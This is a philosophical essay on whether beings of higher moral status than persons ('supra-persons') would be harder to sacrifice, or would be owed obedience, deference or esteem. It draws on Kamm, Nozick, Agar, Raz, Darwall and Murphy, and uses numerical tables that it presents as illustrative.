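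Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, another critic of Kamm, made much the same objection using the idea of *unignorability*. A being is more unignorable if there are fewer circumstances in which others may stand by and let it come to harm. He argued that even if we may violate one person's rights to prevent more violations, our status need not be lower overall, because greater unignorability might make up for the lost inviolability. Insisting that only inviolability counts would beg the question against anyone who didn't already accept Kamm's constraint.

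Kamm replied that someone's saveability should depend on what we ought to do for her as an individual, whereas the number of people on the track is a fact about a group. A better test, she argued, is how great a loss, short of death, we may impose on someone else to save one drowning woman. By analogy, a collector might give up a valuable jug to save many knick-knacks, but that wouldn't show that each knick-knack was worth much.

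Voorhoeve answered that the number of knick-knacks needed to be worth the jug might still reveal something about the value of each. This seems right, because each is worth more if three are enough than if it takes three hundred, and we can learn this only by counting how many together are worth the jug.

Woollard accepts that Kamm has answered the paradox but doubts that Kamm has shown more. She proposes a rival principle, Save, which forbids killing people or letting them die unless this would demand too much of the agent or the only alternatives would result in the loss of at least as many equally important lives. Save would require the bystander to push. Like Kamm's constraint, it covers each person as an individual, and Woollard thinks Kamm must explain why protection from harm reflects our worth better than protection from avoidable death.

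The trade-off between saveability and inviolability depends on everyone having the same status, a restriction Kagan himself included. In a society with two levels, supra-persons could have more of both, because persons could be sacrificed for them. It might be permissible to kill a person to save a supra-person, but wrong to kill a supra-person to save any number of persons. Supra-persons would face the trade-off only among themselves. If others may hardly ever kill one supra-person to save more, each supra-person is safer from sacrifice but has less chance of rescue.

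### Harder to sacrifice, easier to sacrifice

The idea that S has greater protection can combine two claims: that sacrificing S is harder to justify than sacrificing P, and that sacrificing P is easier to justify when it saves supra-persons than when it saves other persons. The following table uses invented numbers for how many lives must be at stake before anyone may kill one being to save them.

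| | To save persons | To save supra-persons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Killing P | 1,000 | 1 |
| Killing S | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Both claims are true here. It takes a thousand times as many lives to justify killing S as to justify killing P, whoever would be saved. Saving one supra-person also does as much to justify a killing as saving a thousand persons, regardless of who the victim is.

In the most striking contrast, we may kill P to save one supra-person, but we may not kill S to save 999,999 persons. Either claim alone would produce a smaller version of this contrast, so we can't tell from it which claim is true. The next table holds the numbers for persons fixed and varies the rest.

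| Victim | Beneficiaries | Both claims true | Only "S is harder to sacrifice" | Only "P is easier to sacrifice for supra-persons" |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | Persons | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| P | Supra-persons | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| S | Persons | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| S | Supra-persons | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

If S is merely harder to sacrifice, P has the same protection against supra-persons as against her neighbours. If P is merely easier to sacrifice for supra-persons, S has no more protection than she does. We may kill either of them to save a thousand persons or ten supra-persons. (The last column uses ten because killing one supra-person to save just one other would be pointless.)

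Supra-persons could be well worth saving and yet easy to sacrifice, odd as that may seem. Suppose that a supra-person's life counts for as much as a hundred persons' lives, that killing a person is permissible only if it saves lives that count for a thousand times as much as hers, and that killing a supra-person is permissible if it saves lives that count for ten times as much as its own. These assumptions produce every number in the last column. The beings might resemble members of a devoted commune who are precious to everyone but can be sacrificed for the common good.

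The same arithmetic helps to separate protection from any extra weight S's interests might have. All the numbers in the four-cell table follow if a supra-person's life counts as much as a thousand persons' lives and killing anyone requires saving lives worth a thousand times as much as the victim's. In that case, S has no special protection from being used, and killing S is harder to justify only because S's life counts for more.

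To test whether supra-persons have special protection, we should compare how many of them must be in danger before we may kill one supra-person to save the others with how many persons must be in danger before we may kill one person to save the others. In each case the victim and the beneficiaries have the same status, so any extra weight their lives carry cancels out. In the four-cell table, both numbers are 1,000. If S is merely harder to sacrifice, the numbers are 1,000,000 and 1,000, so S's protection can't result from its life counting for more.

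Such protection can make P worse off even if it never becomes easier to justify killing her. Agar reports McMahan's view that it could be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to prevent the reactor from destroying a town. Suppose the town has 50,000 inhabitants, all mere persons, and stopping the reactor would kill the only worker on duty. On the numbers above, we may sacrifice the worker if she is a person, but if she is a supra-person, we must let the town be destroyed.

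If S and P are both on duty and either could stop the reactor, we may sacrifice only P. If both were persons, they could draw lots, and P would have a one-in-two chance of dying. With S there, P is certain to be the one who dies, although we may still sacrifice her only if a thousand lives are at stake.

### A level above persons

Nozick thinks animals count for something, and in *Constraints and Animals*, a section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks whether there are limits on what we may do to them. He considers the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we should produce as much happiness as we can for all living beings, but nobody may use a person for the benefit of others. The view does allow us to harm an animal whenever people or other animals would gain more than it would lose.

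Nozick doesn't think the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" is quite right. Taken strictly, it seems to rule out punishing people for cruelty to animals, since that would harm a person for an animal's sake. He also suggests that we might be allowed to cause someone slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from terrible suffering. Perhaps constraints on harming people relax when animals have enough at stake, though not as much as when other people do. He doubts that utilitarianism alone is adequate, even for animals.

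Nozick then wonders whether beings from another galaxy could rank above us morally as we supposedly rank above animals. He describes three levels of protection. Nobody may sacrifice a being at the top level for anyone. Nobody may sacrifice a being at the middle level for its equals or inferiors, but we may sacrifice it for beings above it. We may sacrifice a being at the bottom level for its equals as well as for beings above it. Nozick suggests that people might be at the middle level, although it is natural to put people at the top and animals at the bottom.

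If people were at the middle level, where a being may be sacrificed only for a superior one, we might never have noticed. Nobody may sacrifice a middle-level being in any situation it faces if it never meets a superior. Nozick concludes that a theory that puts people at the middle level fits nearly all our moral judgments as well as one that gives them absolute protection. We have often had to decide whether to sacrifice people for other people, but apart from religious views on which God may sacrifice people for his own purposes, we have no practice at deciding whether to sacrifice them for something higher.

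Nozick imagines visitors who pass through all our stages of moral development as children, then through fourteen more that they can't explain to us. They say that as mature adults they can see that we may be sacrificed for their well-being. But he notes that later stages need not be better ones, since senility also comes after the earlier stages of life.

In *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Clarke and Savulescu extend the comparison with animals and infer that beings with higher moral status than ours might think themselves entitled to eat us, experiment on us and sacrifice many of us to save one of them. They start from their case of the trolley and the five sheep, which doesn't involve sacrifice in the sense of using someone, because the deaths of the sheep do nothing to save the human.

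A strict comparison would also put P at the bottom level rather than the middle. In 2001 British officials ordered the slaughter of healthy cattle and sheep near infected farms to stop foot-and-mouth disease from reaching other herds. If supra-persons stood to us as we stand to cattle, it might be permissible to kill healthy people to protect other people from influenza, but S's higher status gives no reason to accept that.

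### Constraints that strengthen with status

Under Nozick's slogan, a being is either fully protected from being used for others or not protected at all. McMahan favours a gradualist account, on which the constraints against harming a being for the sake of others get stronger as its status rises.

Suppose a vet can save several sick pigs by killing a healthy one and using its organs. Under utilitarianism for animals, she may do this to save two, if all the pigs have equally good lives ahead of them. Someone who would hesitate to kill the healthy pig to save two, but would agree to it to save twenty, thinks that the pig has some protection from use, although far less than a person has. We could then ask how many chimpanzees would have to be saved to justify killing one, and how many supra-persons would have to be saved to justify killing S.

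The gradualist can explain S's protection as a stronger form of the weak protection that a pig already has. But this doesn't imply that protection keeps rising above the level of persons. Clarke and Savulescu report that McMahan has considered a view on which status rises with psychological capacity until it reaches full moral status. A constraint against sacrificing a being could likewise strengthen from pigs to persons and then stay the same.

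Newborn babies are a problem for any account that ties protection to rationality. Lippert-Rasmussen, questioning whether personhood is what makes a being inviolable, points out that common-sense morality doesn't let us torture one newborn to save five from torture, even if none of them has parents or could ever become a person. If babies keep this protection without being rational, it is also unclear why S should gain more of it by reasoning better than P. A gradualist might reply that babies have less protection than we like to think, or that something other than rationality explains their protection.

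McMahan infers that status gives a being a claim to be helped as well as protection from harm. On his view, a person's status strengthens our reason to prevent her suffering as well as our reason not to cause it. Similarly, if the healthy pig's status gives the vet a reason not to kill it, it would be strange if that status gave her no reason to help it when it fell ill.

This gives the gradualist an answer to Kagan. If higher status strengthens claims to be helped as well as constraints on harm, S could be both more saveable and more inviolable than P. But the strength of the claim wouldn't determine the strength of the constraint. S's claim to be helped might be twice as strong as P's, while the constraint against using S might be a thousand times as strong as the constraint against using P.

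### Can anything exceed absolute protection?

A strict Kantian might say that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person as a means, however many lives it would save. If so, the table can't give a number for killing P to save persons, and it is hard to see how S could have more protection. Agar treats this as one of three obstacles to the idea of a status above persons, and answers it with McMahan's claim that inviolability comes in degrees. If we may sacrifice a few workers to save a town, a person's protection is very strong but not absolute, and another being's could be stronger.

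Even if P's protection is absolute, S's could be stronger, because an absolute protection may cover only certain harms. P's might cover death but not a broken arm, so that we could push her off a low wall to save five people, but could never do the same to S. P's protection might also apply only to being harmed as a means, so that we may divert a trolley towards P to save five, but perhaps not towards S. Finally, as in Nozick's middle level, P's protection might be absolute against all persons but much weaker against supra-persons.

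Self-defence is another limit on our inviolability. Suppose a man sleepwalks towards P with an axe. He is innocent, but many people think P may kill him if she has no other way to survive. S, a supra-person, would have greater protection than this man if P had to let S kill her in the same situation. It is hard to see what about S could require this, because P's claim to her own body seems as strong against a supra-person as against another person.

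Protection from sacrifice can't always be reduced to one number. A being S might have absolute protection from being killed as a means but less protection than a person P from minor injuries, for instance because S heals in a second. Even if the injuries were equally bad for both, S could have more protection against one kind of treatment and P against another. We would then need a further argument to say which of them had the higher status.

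### Emergencies and opportunities

The tables cover only lives saved, but people also sacrifice animals for much smaller gains. Agar distinguishes *supreme emergencies*, in which sacrificing someone would prevent a great harm, from *supreme opportunities*, in which it would bring a great benefit. He thinks we may sometimes sacrifice persons for other persons in supreme emergencies, as at the nuclear plant, but not in supreme opportunities. For example, we don't let scientists perform lethal experiments on people, even when we expect very valuable results.

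The line between an emergency and an opportunity is hard to draw. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, so a lethal experiment that led to a perfect vaccine would prevent far more deaths than saving a town from a reactor. Agar counts medical research as an opportunity. One possible difference is that the reactor is about to kill particular people, while the vaccine would save people whom nobody can yet identify. Another is that research usually fails. But many people would forbid even an experiment that was certain to succeed, and they need some explanation of why the reactor is different.

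Agar is most concerned about opportunities for supra-persons, which he expects to be more common than emergencies. Nobody may sacrifice a person for other persons' benefit. One explanation is that persons are capable of practical reason. They would still have this capacity if supra-persons existed, so they would be as safe as before. Another explanation is that persons have the highest status of anyone involved. That would no longer be true in cases involving a supra-person, so it might be permissible to sacrifice a person for the supra-person's benefit.

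Agar favours the explanation from rank because it fits how we already treat things with lower status than persons. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to treat serious human diseases. In both cases we sacrifice something of lower status for something of higher status.

But these examples fit other explanations at least as well. Suppose a vet could perform a lethal experiment on one monkey to find a treatment for a disease that affects only monkeys, so that no being of higher status stands to gain. If having the highest status among those involved were enough to protect a being, this experiment would be as wrong as a lethal experiment on a person for the benefit of other persons, which few people who accept animal research believe. Agar could reply that the combination of P's practical reason and her rank protects her, but the monkey example doesn't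 support this view, because monkeys presumably lack the kind of practical reason that persons have.

In a more general objection to Agar, Michael Hauskeller argues that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacities that strike us as morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing we do to it affects it. We may feed a carrot to a rabbit because the carrot, like the rock, has nothing to lose, and we don't also need to say that the rabbit ranks above it. P can feel, think and dread her own death, and S's existence changes none of this. Hauskeller sees too little reason to expect radically enhanced humans to have a higher status than ours.

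Agar would not expect us to be able to name the capacity that sets S apart. He compares understanding it to understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Someone who really understands the theorem can write out the main steps of its proof as well as state it. Similarly, someone who really understood the reasoning of supra-persons could do some of it herself, and so would be a supra-person. This may explain why P can't describe S's superiority, but it doesn't explain why lacking a capacity should make P usable for S's benefit.

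Thomas Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in supreme emergencies. Agar replies that the known gaps in status, between rocks and animals and between animals and persons, are large. He also returns to his example of a language school, which teaches introductory and intermediate classes quite differently even if the best introductory student knows almost as much Spanish as the weakest intermediate one. But a school groups students into classes because it can't teach each one separately. We have no similar reason to treat two nearly equal beings very differently when deciding whom we may kill.

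### How protection is shared out

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, calls the loss that Agar fears for persons a "meta-harm", which is the loss of becoming more liable to permissible harm. P might suffer this loss even if S never touched her, just as a law that let the police search any house without a warrant would affect people whose houses they never searched.

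Whether P's protection falls when S arrives depends on how we describe it. If persons are at Nozick's middle level, it was always permissible to sacrifice them for supra-persons, even before any existed, so S's arrival changes P's circumstances but not her status. Agar calls S's arrival a moral demotion because he thinks P had her protection by being at the top. Kamm says that inviolability depends on what is permissible and not on what happens, which suggests that it should cover permissions nobody has yet had occasion to use. On that reading, P was never as inviolable as she thought, though she is in more danger now that there are supra-persons for whom she could be sacrificed.

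Douglas points out that a person who became a supra-person would be less liable to be sacrificed. In an earlier article, he argued that ordinary humans could therefore lose some of their immunity to permissible harm without the overall distribution of that immunity getting worse, since other beings may have more of it.

Whether a change in people's protection is an improvement depends on how we judge the distribution. In an invented case, ten persons each have a protection of 1,000, meaning that nobody may kill one of them to save fewer than a thousand others. Four become supra-persons with a protection of 5,000, and the other six fall to 500. Total protection rises from 10,000 to 23,000, but it is no longer equal, and the least protected have half of what they had.

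An egalitarian will think this distribution worse, and so will anyone who judges it by the position of the least protected. Someone who cares only about the total will think it better, but the total means little unless each extra life in the threshold is worth the same. A rise from 1 to 2 could matter a great deal to someone, while a rise from 4,000 to 5,000 would matter only in a rare disaster.

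We also have to decide whose protection to include. If saving only three pigs is enough to justify killing one, then the six persons with a protection of 500 are still far better protected than pigs. If we judged the distribution only by the least protected of all sentient beings, it would be no worse than before, provided that the pigs had not lost protection too.

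## Claims to obedience, deference and esteem

Greater protection doesn't give a being authority over others. Many countries make it a crime to disturb nesting eagles, but people have no duty to obey eagles. In ordinary speech, though, outranking people implies a claim to their deference, so someone who hears that S has higher moral status than P may expect P to show deference, such as by standing when S enters the room.

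"Deference" covers at least four things: obedience, trust in someone's judgement, social precedence and admiration. A private obeys her sergeant. A patient believes the radiologist who tells him that the shadow on his scan is harmless. Guests at a formal dinner wait for the ambassador to sit down. Everyone on a hospital ward may look up to one nurse. These kinds of deference often go to different people. The private may think her sergeant is foolish, and the admired nurse would still have to wait for the ambassador to sit down.

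Henry VI became king of England in 1422, before he was nine months old, and outranked every duke. Although he held the highest rank in the country, he had to obey the governess his council appointed two years later. The council gave her permission, in the king's own name, to chastise him within reason.

### Orders that serve the person who obeys

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when one person's orders bind another. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how subjecting one's will to someone else's could ever be justified. His answer, the *service conception*, is that legitimate authorities help people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions, which we can apply to an example. A guide is leading P down a mountain in fog and, at a fork in the path, tells her to go left.

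P already has reasons that don't depend on the guide, such as getting down alive and being home by dark. The guide's order binds her only if it comes from his attempt to weigh those reasons, a condition Raz calls the *dependence thesis*. If he sends her left because his brother runs an inn on that side, the order doesn't bind her.

P must also do better at acting on her reasons if she tries to follow the guide's orders than if she doesn't. Raz calls this the *normal justification thesis*. If every fork has one safe path, which P would choose 70 per cent of the time and the guide 95 per cent, P does much better by following him.

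Finally, acting well in the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. Under this *independence condition*, the guide may choose P's path but not her husband, even if the guide is a good judge of husbands.

If the guide meets all three conditions, his order gives P a reason to go left. It also gives her what Raz calls an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on her own grounds for going right. This makes sense because P gains from having a guide only at the forks where she thinks he is wrong. If she obeyed him only when she agreed with him, she would always take the path she would have chosen anyway, and she would still be right only 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the guide is right about eight times out of nine when they disagree.

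None of the three conditions concerns the guide's moral status, and his authority varies in ways that moral status can't. He has no authority over a shepherd who knows the mountain better than he does, and his authority over P ends when they reach the road. The same limits apply if S is the guide, and if P is the one who knows the mountain, S should follow her.

If S were wiser than P about nearly everything, S could have authority over much of P's life. But a mere person who knew as much could have the same authority. We could also accept S's guidance on many subjects and still toss a coin to decide whether S or P gets the last headache tablet. The independence condition would also leave some decisions to P, however wise S was. Raz thinks that people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing their projects and relationships, which S can't do for P.

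The same reasoning applies to belief. McMyler describes how the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's account from orders to testimony, so that an authority's word can replace a person's other reasons for believing something. If S has inspected a bridge and tells P that it is unsafe, P shouldn't weigh this against her own impression that it looks solid, since S has probably allowed for how it looks. P should believe S because S is reliable about bridges, and she would have the same reason to believe a human engineer with the same record.

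### Wisdom that P can't check

P may be unable to tell whether S is as wise as it claims to be. Kirby asks whether, on Raz's view, an authority is legitimate only if its subjects reliably believe that it meets the conditions. Raz sometimes implies this, as when he writes that an authority's legitimacy has to be knowable to its subjects. Their obedience is then an exercise of their own judgement, like deciding to trust a map. But Raz also defends governments that promote a good life. Kirby argues that this defence works only if subjects don't need such a belief, and concludes that Raz has to choose between requiring the belief and keeping the defence.

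Whether authority has to be knowable matters a good deal to P. She can check S's record on bridges and floods without following S's reasoning. But suppose S tells her to leave her dying father and work on a dam in another country, because that is what she morally ought to do. No observable result will show her whether S is right. She might have some evidence if she had often resisted S's moral advice at first and later come to understand it, but S is supposed to be superior partly because its moral reasoning is beyond her. If authority has to be knowable, S will have the most authority over P in engineering and the least on the moral questions where its superiority was supposed to matter most. If it doesn't have to be knowable, P may have a duty to leave her father that she has no way of discovering.

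Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Suppose P would have a more comfortable old age if she treated S's financial advice as binding, but she buys a motorcycle instead. She has been foolish, but it is much less clear that she has wronged S or that S may demand an explanation. For Darwall, authority includes a right to hold people to account, and being right more often than someone doesn't make that person answerable to you. A private who disobeys her sergeant, by contrast, has to answer for it even if her own plan was just as good.

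If Darwall is correct, S's wisdom gives P an excellent reason to listen but doesn't give S a right to command. Someone who believes in rank might argue that S's higher status gives S that right. But Darwall thinks all persons share the basic authority to make moral demands on one another, so P could also hold S to account.

### More admirable, but not higher

People say that everyone is entitled to respect, but also that some people deserve it and others don't. Darwall's 1977 solution to this puzzle, as Lingle explains in *Rethinking Respect*, is that "respect" names two different things. *Recognition respect* is a disposition to give something appropriate weight when deciding what to do. *Appraisal respect* is a positive assessment of a person or of the good qualities of her character. A nurse who asks a murderer's permission before changing his dressing shows him recognition respect, even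 if she doesn't think well of him.

DeGrazia suggested that his strong-willed enhanced people might have a higher moral status than ours. Buchanan replied that they would be more morally admirable than us but would not have a higher status. In Darwall's terms, they would deserve more appraisal respect but the same recognition respect.

This fits how we think about exceptionally good humans. Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, expects morally enhanced beings to resemble the best people we know, and borrows some examples from Zagzebski. One is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector and former thief who helped Jews hide from the Nazis in the sewers of Lvov until July 1944. They paid him at first, but he came to regard saving them as his mission. Socha was a far better man than a neighbour who would have sold them to the Germans. Yet if the two men had had the same toothache, Socha's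 pain would not have been worse to leave untreated because he was braver. (Perhaps he deserved to have a dentist see him first, but desert is one of the things a matched comparison holds equal.)

Another of Zagzebski's examples is Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where volunteers live with people who have mental disabilities. In 2020, the year after he died, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche concluded that he had manipulated at least six women into sexual relationships. Many people stopped admiring him, but nobody inferred that he lacked the moral status of a person.

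Admiration also depends on how someone came to be good. According to Zagzebski, we admire acquired traits more than those that come from natural temperament. If S owes its kindness to an injection, it might treat everyone better than Socha did and still deserve less admiration. But if moral status depends on a being's present capacities, S's status would be the same however it got them.

Crutchfield argues that morally enhanced beings would put others' interests before their own, because the best people do. If that is right, S will probably offer P its seat. But we can't infer what P owes S from a prediction about how S would behave.

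Darwall's distinction does not by itself prove Buchanan's conclusion. Recognition respect means giving something *appropriate* weight, and anyone who believes in a higher status will say that the appropriate weight is greater for S than for P. Buchanan also needs the premise, which he takes from Kant, that all beings who can be accountable for reasons have the high status we associate with persons. On the threshold view, S and P then have the same status, because both can be accountable for reasons.

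Buchanan then asks DeGrazia what else could place S higher. If a greater capacity for accountability always brought a higher status, some ordinary adults would outrank others. If there is instead a threshold, Buchanan objects that DeGrazia hasn't said where it lies. DeGrazia could fairly reply that nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap either. But we do know what heaps are made of, and someone who puts S above a second threshold should likewise be able to say which property S has enough of.

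Lingle thinks Darwall mistakes the grounds of appraisal respect for the respect itself. She can see that Carolina Herrera is an excellent fashion designer, but she can't sincerely say that she respects her as one. She thinks respecting someone means valuing that person's perspective and so being inclined to see things as they do. This takes some effort to understand them and some openness to their influence.

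P might then find it easier to admire S than to respect it. If S's thoughts are so far above hers that she can't share any of them, her attitude may be more like awe at a mountain. S could also deserve P's esteem without having a *claim* to it. Similarly, Lingle doesn't seem to wrong Herrera by feeling little about her work, and nobody has time to take the perspective of every person who deserves it.

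Lingle goes further and derives the respect we owe to all persons from this more demanding attitude. She proposes that we owe people the outward conduct of someone who has the attitude, which we can show without having it ourselves. The two kinds of respect would then be more closely related than Darwall supposed. But we owe this conduct to people whatever their merits, so S's greater merits would not entitle it to more.

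### Natural slaves, dukes and everybody else

For much of history, respect mainly meant respect for superiors. Mordacci argues in *A Short History and Theory of Respect* that this hierarchical notion is the fundamental one, and that equal respect was a decisive change made mainly by Enlightenment thinkers, Kant in particular.

Aristotle offered the best-known philosophical defence of human hierarchy. He argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature because they lack the capacity to deliberate. In his view, they can understand reasons when others give them but can't work out for themselves what to do, so they need masters. He didn't think the difference followed racial lines, and *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* connects this with the fact that slaves in ancient Greece came from many countries.

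Aristotle's argument begins with competence, as Raz's does. But even if some people were as helpless as Aristotle describes, it would justify giving them guardians, not masters. Aristotle says that slavery is good for natural slaves, but also that a master rules mainly for his own benefit and only incidentally for the slave's, whereas a father rules his children for their good. A master who enriches himself by sending a man down a silver mine hasn't tried to weigh the man's own reasons, so his order fails Raz's dependence thesis. To justify slavery rather than guardianship, Aristotle also needs to claim that some people exist for others to use, and a lack of foresight is no evidence for that.

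Another passage in the *Politics* is closer to the case of S. Aristotle imagines a man whose virtue and political ability are so great that everyone else's combined can't compare. He would be like a god among men, and making laws for him would be as absurd as claiming to rule over Zeus, so the natural course is for everyone to obey him gladly. But Aristotle is discussing who should govern, and the man's claim to obedience depends on how well he would do it. The argument therefore doesn't support a claim by a being of higher status who has no gift for politics.

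Hardly anyone thinks that an infant matters less than her parents because they are in charge of her, and many parents would die to save her. Yet parents control an infant's life more completely than most masters control a slave's. They decide what she eats, when she sleeps and which doctor sees her. At first she can't obey orders, so they exercise authority by making decisions for her, and only later by telling her what to do.

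The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between condition status and sortal status helps to explain the difference. A *condition status* comes from a situation that anyone might be in, such as bankruptcy, military service or childhood, which a child's parents were once in themselves. A *sortal status* supposedly comes from the sort of person someone permanently is, as in old beliefs about serfs, nobles and natural slaves. If P could have an operation next year that would give her all of S's abilities, her position under S's guidance would look more like a child's than a serf's. S could have full authority over her in the meantime without any claim to be a higher sort of being.

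Aristocratic rank doesn't depend on competence, even in theory. A duke goes in to dinner before a Nobel laureate because a convention puts dukes first. Conventions can create real duties, and someone who refuses to stand when a judge enters the courtroom may be doing something wrong. If a country adopted the custom of standing for supra-persons, P might have a duty to stand for S, but she would also have to stand for grandmothers if that were the custom. To find out whether precedence reflects moral status, we have to ask whether P would owe it to S without such a custom.

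Waldron thinks we should keep the idea of rank and give everyone a high one. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, he points out that "dignity" once meant the standing of nobles and office-holders. He argues that human dignity today is an equal status that includes much of what only nobles used to have. One of his examples is a countess who was arrested for debt in the early seventeenth century, although English law allowed only commoners, not people of her rank, to be arrested for that. Later reforms largely ended imprisonment for debt, so ordinary people gained a protection that had belonged to the nobility.

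Waldron's proposal to extend a noble's privileges to everyone works best for protections and worst for deference. Everyone can be safe from arrest for debt and have a hearing before a court passes sentence. But not everyone can go through the door first, and a duke's right to command his servants would be worth nothing if everyone were a duke.

In a society where all persons hold a high rank, S and other supra-persons might claim a higher one. P would lose little dignity if S only went through doors ahead of her, since she could keep her vote, her right to a hearing and her protection from arrest. She would lose much more if S could give her orders, because part of the dignity Waldron describes is being treated as someone able to run her own life. Giving all persons a high rank doesn't rule out a higher one, but any higher rank has to be compatible with the one persons already have.

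### Why obey or worship a god?

Many believers think people have a duty to obey God, not just good reason to follow God's advice. The duty might come from God's goodness and knowledge, from God's having created us, or from God's sheer greatness. Only in the last case would people be deferring to God's status.

The philosopher Mark Murphy examined these grounds in *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002). He separates the claim that we have decisive reason to do whatever God commands from the claim that God's commands are part of what gives us that reason. If a perfectly good and all-knowing God tells a woman to visit her sick aunt, she can be certain that she ought to go. But perhaps she ought to have gone anyway, and God has only informed her of it. God's goodness and knowledge could make divine commands perfectly reliable without giving them any authority of their own.

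Creation is a more promising source of a right to command. John Locke wrote that people are God's property because God made them. But parents also make their children, though in a lesser way, and have no right to their lifelong obedience. Gratitude has similar limits. A woman whose mother gave her a kidney owes her a great deal but doesn't have to marry the man her mother prefers. A right based on creation would also have little to do with status. Suppose two gods are equally great, but only one of them made a particular person. If she has to obey only the god who made her, her duty doesn't come from that god's greatness.

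Someone might argue that a perfect being has authority over everyone, because it lacks no perfection and such authority is a perfection. One can reply that even a perfect being has only the powers that it is possible to have. To conclude that God has authority over a person simply by being greater than she is, we first need to know that authority can arise in that way, which is the point in dispute.

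Murphy, a theist, concludes that none of the usual arguments succeeds. He thinks people have decisive reason to place themselves under God's rule, but that God has authority over them only once they have done so. On this view, even the greatest possible being would have authority over P only if she had chosen to place herself under its rule.

Darwall reaches a similar limit by a different argument. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought that moral obligations come from the commands of a superior who can hold us to account. Darwall agrees that obligation involves accountability, but argues that God can't be the only one with the authority to demand it. To hold P responsible rather than merely frighten her, God has to treat her as able to judge her own conduct and blame herself when she does wrong, which means she must share some of that authority.

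Worship seems to go beyond both obedience and admiration. A believer may admire hundreds of people and worship only God. James Rachels argued in 1971 that nothing could deserve worship, because worship requires total submission and a moral agent must never give up acting on her own judgement. A believer can reply that she uses her own judgement when she decides that a command comes from a good God, much as P uses hers when she decides to trust the guide. In *The Grounds of Worship* (2006), Tim Bayne and Yujin Nagasawa examined several proposed grounds for a duty to worship and found problems with each.

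Murphy's later book *God's Own Ethics* (2017) argues that a perfect being is worthy of worship by its nature, but worthy of our allegiance only because of how it has freely chosen to treat us. If he is right, even the greatest possible being might deserve our worship without having a claim to our allegiance.

A being above humans but below God has an even weaker claim to worship. In the Book of Revelation, John falls down to worship at the feet of an angel, who tells him to worship God instead because the angel is only a fellow servant. Christians have traditionally placed angels above humans in the order of creation, but that rank doesn't entitle angels to worship, and S is much more like an angel than like God.

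### An order on an empty train

To test whether higher moral status alone creates a duty to defer, we have to remove every other possible source of that duty. Suppose S, a being of higher status, and P, a person, are alone in a railway carriage with plenty of equally good seats. S knows nothing about the seats that P doesn't. No law or custom requires people to obey S, and P has promised S nothing and owes it no gratitude. S tells P to move to the other side of the carriage. Does P do anything wrong by staying where she is?

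S may simply prefer that P move. If S's interests weigh more than hers, P may have some reason to please S, but she would have the same reason if S had not asked and she had guessed what it wanted. A right to obedience would instead be a power in Hohfeld's sense, so P's duty would end as soon as S withdrew the order, even if S still wanted her to move just as much.

Anyone who thinks S has this power because of its status must explain how S's nature could give it control over P's duties. Superior reasoning, the most obvious explanation, doesn't help here because there is nothing about the seats for S to reason better about. A defender would also have to say how far the power extends, including whether S could order P to change husbands as well as seats, and what P should do if a second supra-person tells her to stay put. And if P's refusal wrongs S, as disobeying a real authority is supposed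 to do, S must have some complaint beyond not having got its way.

Our treatment of animals doesn't show whether a being with higher moral status could claim obedience from persons. People think they matter more than dogs and train dogs to obey, but a dog that ignores a whistle hasn't wronged anyone, because dogs have no duties. The same is true of the other beings that most people confidently rank below persons. In slavery and hereditary rank, the precedents we do have, one responsible being supposedly owed another obedience because of what each of them was, but the people giving the orders were not a higher sort of being.

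## Whether one kind of superiority brings the others with it

S might have a better claim than P to the last headache tablet without having any right to order her to move across a railway carriage. We can test whether any of the four kinds of superiority can exist without the others by trying to describe a moral code in which it does.

In a hypothetical town, the clinic counts S's headache as equal to ten of P's when it shares out medicine that nobody owns yet. The townspeople don't use this multiplier for anything else. They follow the same rule for borrowing a boat whoever owns it, they count each life once when they ask whether they may kill one resident to save others, and nobody takes orders from S. This arrangement has a familiar parallel in public housing, where many councils give long-standing residents priority without giving them stronger rights over their own furniture.

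Stronger rights can also exist alone. In one town, S and P toss a coin for the tablet and have equal protection from being killed, but reading S's diary might take more justification than reading P's. In another town, killing S as a means of saving others might be harder to justify than killing P, although lifeguards who can reach only one of them still toss a coin.

Deference is the hardest kind of superiority to isolate, because a power to give orders can produce all the other advantages. S could order P to hand over the tablet, lend the boat or throw herself in front of the trolley. To prevent this, the code has to limit which orders S may give, as armies do. A sergeant can order a private to dig a trench but not to give him her watch. If S may tell P only where to sit and when to speak, S is superior only in being owed deference.

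All four codes are coherent, so none of the four meanings contains another. This result is weak because even an arbitrary code can be coherent, such as one that gives S's interests more weight on Tuesdays. We also want to know whether a good reason for accepting one kind of superiority would commit us to another.

### From heavier interests to stronger rights

If S's headache in the clinic matters ten times as much as P's because of what S is, then the loss of S's boat by the river should also matter ten times as much as the loss of P's, unless there is a reason to treat the two cases differently. Taking S's boat is then harder to justify. So giving S's interests more weight also gives S stronger rights, provided that the strength of a right depends on how much its owner stands to lose.

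Not every right works that way. The multiplier doesn't protect S's diary if S would lose nothing when someone read it. Someone who thinks that rights protect our authority over our own affairs may say the same about boats, since P has just as much right to refuse to lend hers when her reason is silly. Extra weight also can't give S a kind of right that P lacks.

The multiplier also makes it easier to justify S taking P's boat. Someone who only meant that others should leave S's things alone has no reason to accept this.

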